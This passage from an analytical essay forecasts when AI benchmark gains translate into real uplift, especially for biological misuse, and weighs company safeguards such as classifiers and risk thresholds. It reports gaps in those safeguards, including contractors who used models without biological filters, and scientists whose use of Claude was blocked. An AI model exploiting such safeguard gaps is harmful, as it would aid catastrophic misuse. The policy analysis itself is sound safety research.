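Six fields sound like a reasonable sample, but they share the same models. GPT-4's release started the clock in both law and medicine, and a better model from Anthropic or OpenAI can shorten the lag in every field at once. If n fields have lags with an average correlation of ρ, they give about as much information about the typical lag as this many independent fields:

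n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between the fields' lags is 0.5, which is only a guess, six fields provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. We can't estimate the real correlation from so few lags, several of which are censored.

A second problem is that people choose the start and end events after seeing what happened. A forecaster looking for a lag of about a year can find one in almost any field. In mathematics, it took 10 months to get from olympiad gold to the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. In cybersecurity, it took 12 months from the first expert task that a model completed to agents that could carry out simulated attacks for people without expertise. In medicine, it took at most 13 months from GPT-4's exam results to better treatment plans on paper. But if we measure from the saturation of FrontierMath Tier 4 in mathematics, or from the results of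 Claude Mythos Preview in cybersecurity, the lag to the same end events disappears or becomes negative.

To test the rule properly, a forecaster would have to choose a field where the outcome is still open and name the benchmark, the score and the evidence of usefulness in advance. Nobody did this for the six fields, so their lags can suggest a range without confirming a rule.

The results agree better when we compare similar tasks instead of whole fields. Beginners doing self-contained work on a screen gained early in software, law and biology. For forecasting whether AI will help pharmacists check prescriptions, the trial on debt lawsuits is therefore probably a better starting point than the average lag in software, because reviewers in that trial also compared short documents against fixed requirements.

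### Sudden jumps or steady gains

Whether one field can help forecast another also depends on how models improve. Practitioners should see progress coming if AI improves slowly everywhere, but if it goes from useless to excellent at a task within months, an early failure is little guide to how it will perform next year. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech, set out to test which pattern holds.

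Forty-one models wrote answers to examples of more than 6,000 tasks from the US government's database of occupations. People with experience of the job then rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the work without edits. Averaged over all models, 60% of answers reached that level.

Models' success rates fell only slowly as tasks got longer. If a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at one task, the curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted gives it a 43% chance at a task ten times as long. The curve they fitted to METR's data gives it 25%. Newer models raised the success rate by about the same amount on short and long tasks, and in nearly all kinds of jobs. This supports the premise that progress in one field comes with progress in others.

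But it doesn't show software consistently ahead of other fields. Models produced acceptable answers to 55.6% of computer and mathematical tasks, 64.9% of tasks for healthcare professionals and 49.8% of legal tasks. The computing tasks took people 20 hours on average and the healthcare tasks under four, which may explain part of the difference between those two fields.

The best models went from about 60% to just over 70% on 90-minute tasks between spring 2024 and summer 2025. On the same logistic curve, getting from 70% to 90% would take roughly four more years. So with the same models, a field where 70% is enough would have had useful AI in 2025, while one that needs 90% would wait until about 2029. Actual progress may already be faster than this, because the data end before the large advances of 2026.

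The tasks were also easier for AI than real jobs are. Each prompt contained all the necessary context, and Mertens and colleagues had used GPT-4 to select tasks on which AI might save at least 10% of the time. They also told the models to answer in no more than 700 words. An answer that short can hardly replace 20 hours of engineering, so raters may have graded the longest tasks leniently, which would make the curve look flatter than it is.

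Progress on some harder tests, such as FrontierMath Tier 4 and complete simulated cyberattacks, has looked much more like a jump. Average progress across thousands of office tasks can be steady even if progress on particular tasks is sudden. The steady average is not very reassuring about dangerous uses, because particular tasks matter more for them.

### What forecasters got right and wrong

In late 2024 and early 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI, surveyed 421 people on how they expected AI to progress during 2025. Most had some experience in the field, and they expected faster progress than most people do. The table shows their median answers, from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

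| Question | When the survey opened | Forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
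| OpenAI raises its biological risk level to "high" | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |

The benchmark forecasts were good, though OpenAI announced o3, which raised the FrontierMath score to 24%, while the survey was open. The clear exception was Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI found that many forecasters had thought the benchmark sounded hard and hadn't extrapolated the trend, and that others had expected companies to keep quiet about high hacking scores. The best score rose by about 4 points a month, so the forecast was about five months behind. A forecast of when AI would help hackers, if based on the Cybench forecast, would have been at least five months late even before adding the lag between benchmark scores and usefulness.

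Forecasters did worse on effects outside the tests. They predicted about half the actual revenue, and even with a more up-to-date starting figure, they would probably have predicted no more than about $19 billion. Revenue doesn't measure uplift, but this underestimate is hard to reconcile with the view that people always expect too much of AI.

The question about biological risk is a poor test of whether forecasters underestimated uplift, because it depended on OpenAI's own classification, and companies were tightening safeguards because they could not rule out danger. A forecaster could have correctly predicted how much AI would help a novice but misjudged how cautious OpenAI would be. The 2026 survey also covers uplift, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

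Forecasts of AI progress in biology have been wrong in both directions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most of the 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. Further testing showed that o3 had already done so by April 2025.

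Another group later overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices in Active Site's trial would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
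| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Everyone's median forecast | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Parry and colleagues conclude that the virologists did worst, which is true when judged by the percentages. But the last column, which divides one median by the other, suggests that the virologists' main mistake was to overestimate novices. They expected AI to make a smaller relative difference than the superforecasters did. With only 17 virologists, this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to dismiss their knowledge when forecasting uplift.

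After seeing the result, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They may have given too much weight to one small trial, since RAND's hacking trial was out of date within months. Laboratory work should change more slowly, but a rise of only four percentage points over four years implies that several generations of better models would hardly help.

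The two studies also show how hard it is to stick to a forecast about what would be alarming. In the first, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. AI had matched them by the time of the second study, but the median forecaster in that study put the chance of a similar disaster at 0.3%, far below 1.5%. The people and the exact definition were different, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves.

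### A worked forecast

Suppose a model has just scored well on a benchmark in some field, and we want to forecast when AI will measurably help people there. We might guess that the lag has a median of 12 months, as in software, and a one-in-ten chance of exceeding 36 months, because some lags have already passed 19 months and still not ended. We can conveniently describe this guess with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the lag follows a bell curve. This distribution allows for a few very long lags, but it rules out negative ones, which do occur.

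The chance that the lag T lasts longer than t months is then:

P(T > t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/12) / 0.857)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 0.857 is the spread that puts the 90th percentile at 36 months. If AI has not become useful by month t, the new median m is the point that half of the remaining probability lies beyond:

P(T > m) = ½ P(T > t)

There is a 90% chance that the lag lasts beyond month 4, so finding no uplift then rules out only a tenth of the original probability. The new median is about 13 months, the point with 45% of the original probability beyond it. Only 28% of the original probability lies beyond month 20, so finding no uplift then moves the median to about 31 months.

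An early null result is therefore weak evidence, because almost everybody expected it. It also doesn't mean a longer wait from that point on. The median remaining wait is 9 months at month 4 and 11 months at month 20.

This calculation assumes that we would certainly notice uplift if it existed, but real trials often miss it. Active Site's trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If the uplift we care about is that size, a null result from such a small trial at month 4 moves the median from 12 months to only 12.5. The same result at month 20 moves the median to about 14 months, compared with 31 if detection were certain.

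Counting from April 2025, December 2026 is month 20 in biology. Active Site's trial took place by about month 4, and nobody has published a laboratory trial of similar size with newer models. The lack of a newer trial is not a null result, so a forecaster who started with this distribution should not move the median to 31 months. They should make the small adjustment for the 2025 trial and then account for the time since then, which gives a chance of about 70% that AI already helps novices in the laboratory.

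### Adjusting the forecast to the field

Physical work probably makes lags longer, so 70% is probably too high for novices in a laboratory. The table shows results for a shorter median lag of 6 months and a longer one of 24 months, with the same spread around the median. Both medians are judgments made after seeing the results from the six fields.

| Kind of work | Median lag | Chance it has ended by month 4 | By month 20 | New median if no uplift by month 4 | If none by month 20 |
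|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a screen, quick to check | 6 months | 32% | 92% | 9 months | 27 months |
| No particular advantage or handicap | 12 months | 10% | 72% | 13 months | 31 months |
| Physical, slow to check | 24 months | 2% | 42% | 24 months | 38 months |

The time needed to check answers should have the largest effect on the lag in office work. The lag should be short if somebody can reject a bad answer in a minute, and much longer if review takes half as long as the job itself.

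For physical work, it helps to forecast the planning and the hands-on steps separately. Planning a DNA assembly happens on a screen, so the first or second row may suit it, while growing cells belongs in the third. The forecast for the whole project depends mostly on the part people are worst at. Better plans would help a novice with good lab technique who has picked the wrong pieces of DNA a lot, but would do little for one who keeps contaminating the cells.

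A user's skill can lengthen or shorten the estimated lag. In software the lag was longer for experts, but in laboratory work it may be longer for novices. It is probably shortest for people in between, who know enough to spot a bad answer but face a step they have never done, such as a biologist trained in bacteria who has to work with viruses. For people who mean harm, the lag is also shorter if they can easily try again and nobody is watching.

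The table also shows why null results are more informative in some fields than in others. A null result from an early trial is mildly surprising in a field with quick checks, where the lag had a one-in-three chance of being over, but it adds almost no information in laboratory work.

### Safeguards before proof

AI companies acted on the risk of uplift in biology without waiting for proof. Anthropic introduced stricter protections (ASL-3) in May 2025, a month before Active Site's trial began, and OpenAI raised its biological risk level the same year. Neither had evidence from a large laboratory trial that its models helped novices. Active Site's trial, the first of that kind, later found no significant effect.

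Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a known kind of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new kind without the leading specialist they would otherwise need, one of perhaps a few hundred.

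At the lower threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers (programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones), exemptions for trusted users, and measures against theft of the model. At the higher threshold, it promises protections at least as strong for a wider range of uses. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's commitment to these protections, unlike some others in the policy, doesn't depend on what its competitors do. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on December 2.

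Companies can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Some revision is sensible as people learn more, but changes make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a model has stayed below a threshold or the threshold has moved.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities as one of three areas where AI could do severe harm. In May, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that it still bases its handling of the most serious risks on this framework. It has since used similar reasoning in cybersecurity, announcing after tests of a newer model that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Critical is the highest level in the framework.

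If a company acts whenever it can't rule out danger, the burden of proof shifts to showing safety. A null result from a small trial then isn't enough to justify removing a safeguard, because it doesn't rule out much. But no trial can exclude every possible benefit to an attacker, so the company still has to decide how large an effect it is worried about and how sure it needs to be.

### Regular trials, and whom to test

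Writing for METR, Luca Righetti separates the decision of when a company should start building safeguards from the later decision of when they must work reliably. Righetti argues that companies should start before any trial shows a need, because classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that began only after a worrying result would have to delay its model or release it with safeguards untested in practice.

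Trials are also too slow to run before every release, because companies often have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while a laboratory trial takes months. The twice-yearly trials that Righetti proposes would therefore not be tied to any one release, and would check whether the benchmarks are still a good guide. Companies would rely on the benchmarks between trials.

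Even on this schedule, the public might not learn that a model helps novices until about 14 months after its release. A model released just after one trial began could go untested for six months, until the next trial. Active Site's trial lasted two months, and its results came out about six months after it ended. The researchers could warn companies privately much sooner. A trial as small as the first might also fail to detect the uplift.

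Righetti accepts this delay only for models that a company can still control. If a trial finds a problem with a model that runs on the company's own computers, the company can tighten its safeguards within days. It can't do that with an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a trial after release comes too late to change who has access.

Another objection is that trials with novices test the wrong people. AI may make trained biologists dangerous long before it helps an undergraduate, and people with advanced training have carried out past attacks. Leaders of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme had graduate degrees, and American investigators concluded that a government biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. If companies wait for novices to succeed, they may miss the greater danger of AI helping trained biologists.

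The case for testing novices is that there are so many of them. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass death, there would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates. The two groups would pose the same total risk if an expert were 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice. A ratio that high is quite possible for a whole attack, because a novice's chance may be close to zero. If a novice's chance is one in a million and an expert's is one in a hundred, experts are the greater danger even though there are fewer of them.

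So it makes sense to test both, and to give most weight to people with some relevant training, who are fairly numerous and may need help with only a few steps. They are harder to compare with one another than novices are, because their experience varies so much. Researchers could get around this by having each biologist do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order, so that each serves as their own control.

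In September, Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. This suggests that safeguards designed only to stop amateurs would miss some of the people Anthropic worries about, though it doesn't prove that the scientists wanted a weapon or that Claude made them more capable.

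### Acting too early and acting too late

Early safeguards mainly burden legitimate scientists. Suppose ten in a million conversations about biology are dangerous, and a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It would block about 10,000 harmless conversations to stop at most ten dangerous ones. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring sensitive work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The same cut would reduce the 10,000 wrongly blocked conversations in the example to about 1,500.

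That change came two months after the model's release. Until then, some biologists had a less useful tool, and if their work was on vaccines or disease surveillance, the delay may also have reduced safety somewhat. But Anthropic could correct the mistake, partly because people were using the safeguards and complaining about them. Righetti similarly argues that early deployment gives a company time to reduce false alarms.

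Deploying safeguards early also reveals gaps in them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that some of Anthropic's contractors used its models for 11 months without the biological classifiers. A company that waited for a trial to prove uplift before switching on its safeguards might not discover such a gap until the model was already dangerous.

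The harm from acting too late depends on how much uplift raises the risk of a disaster. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a new trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A large outbreak was defined as one with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, so the extra 0.4 percentage points add at least 400 expected deaths or $4 billion in expected damage that year. These estimates are guesses about a very rare event, but they suggest that the stakes justify a lot of inconvenience.

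Safeguards would not remove all of that risk. In the earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of DNA to screen customers and orders. Since the experts considered both measures together, we can't tell how much the AI companies' protections would reduce the risk alone.

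We can combine these costs with the worked forecast. Let c be the monthly cost of safeguards, and H the monthly harm they would prevent if AI really does give dangerous uplift. A company should have them in place once the probability p that uplift has arrived is high enough:

p > c / H

If the harm is 20 times the cost, the threshold is 5%. With a median lag of 12 months, the forecast reaches 5% about 3 months after the benchmark result. If safeguards take 3 months to build, work on them should start on the day of the result. With the longer median lag of 24 months for laboratory work, the safeguards should be ready after about 6 months. If harm and cost were nearly equal, a company could wait much longer.

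By contrast, a company that wanted to be 95% sure uplift had arrived, and had only the forecast with a 12-month median, would wait 49 months. The best argument for funding a good trial is that it could shorten that wait. But no plausible trial would justify waiting if a single failure could kill 100,000 people and the safeguards can be loosened within weeks.

A company that publishes a model's weights can't add safeguards later, so before release it has to consider the uplift that the model might provide over years of use, as tools improve and users gain practice. By the same forecast with a 12-month median, a model with a 10% chance of being dangerously useful within 4 months has a 90% chance within 36 months.
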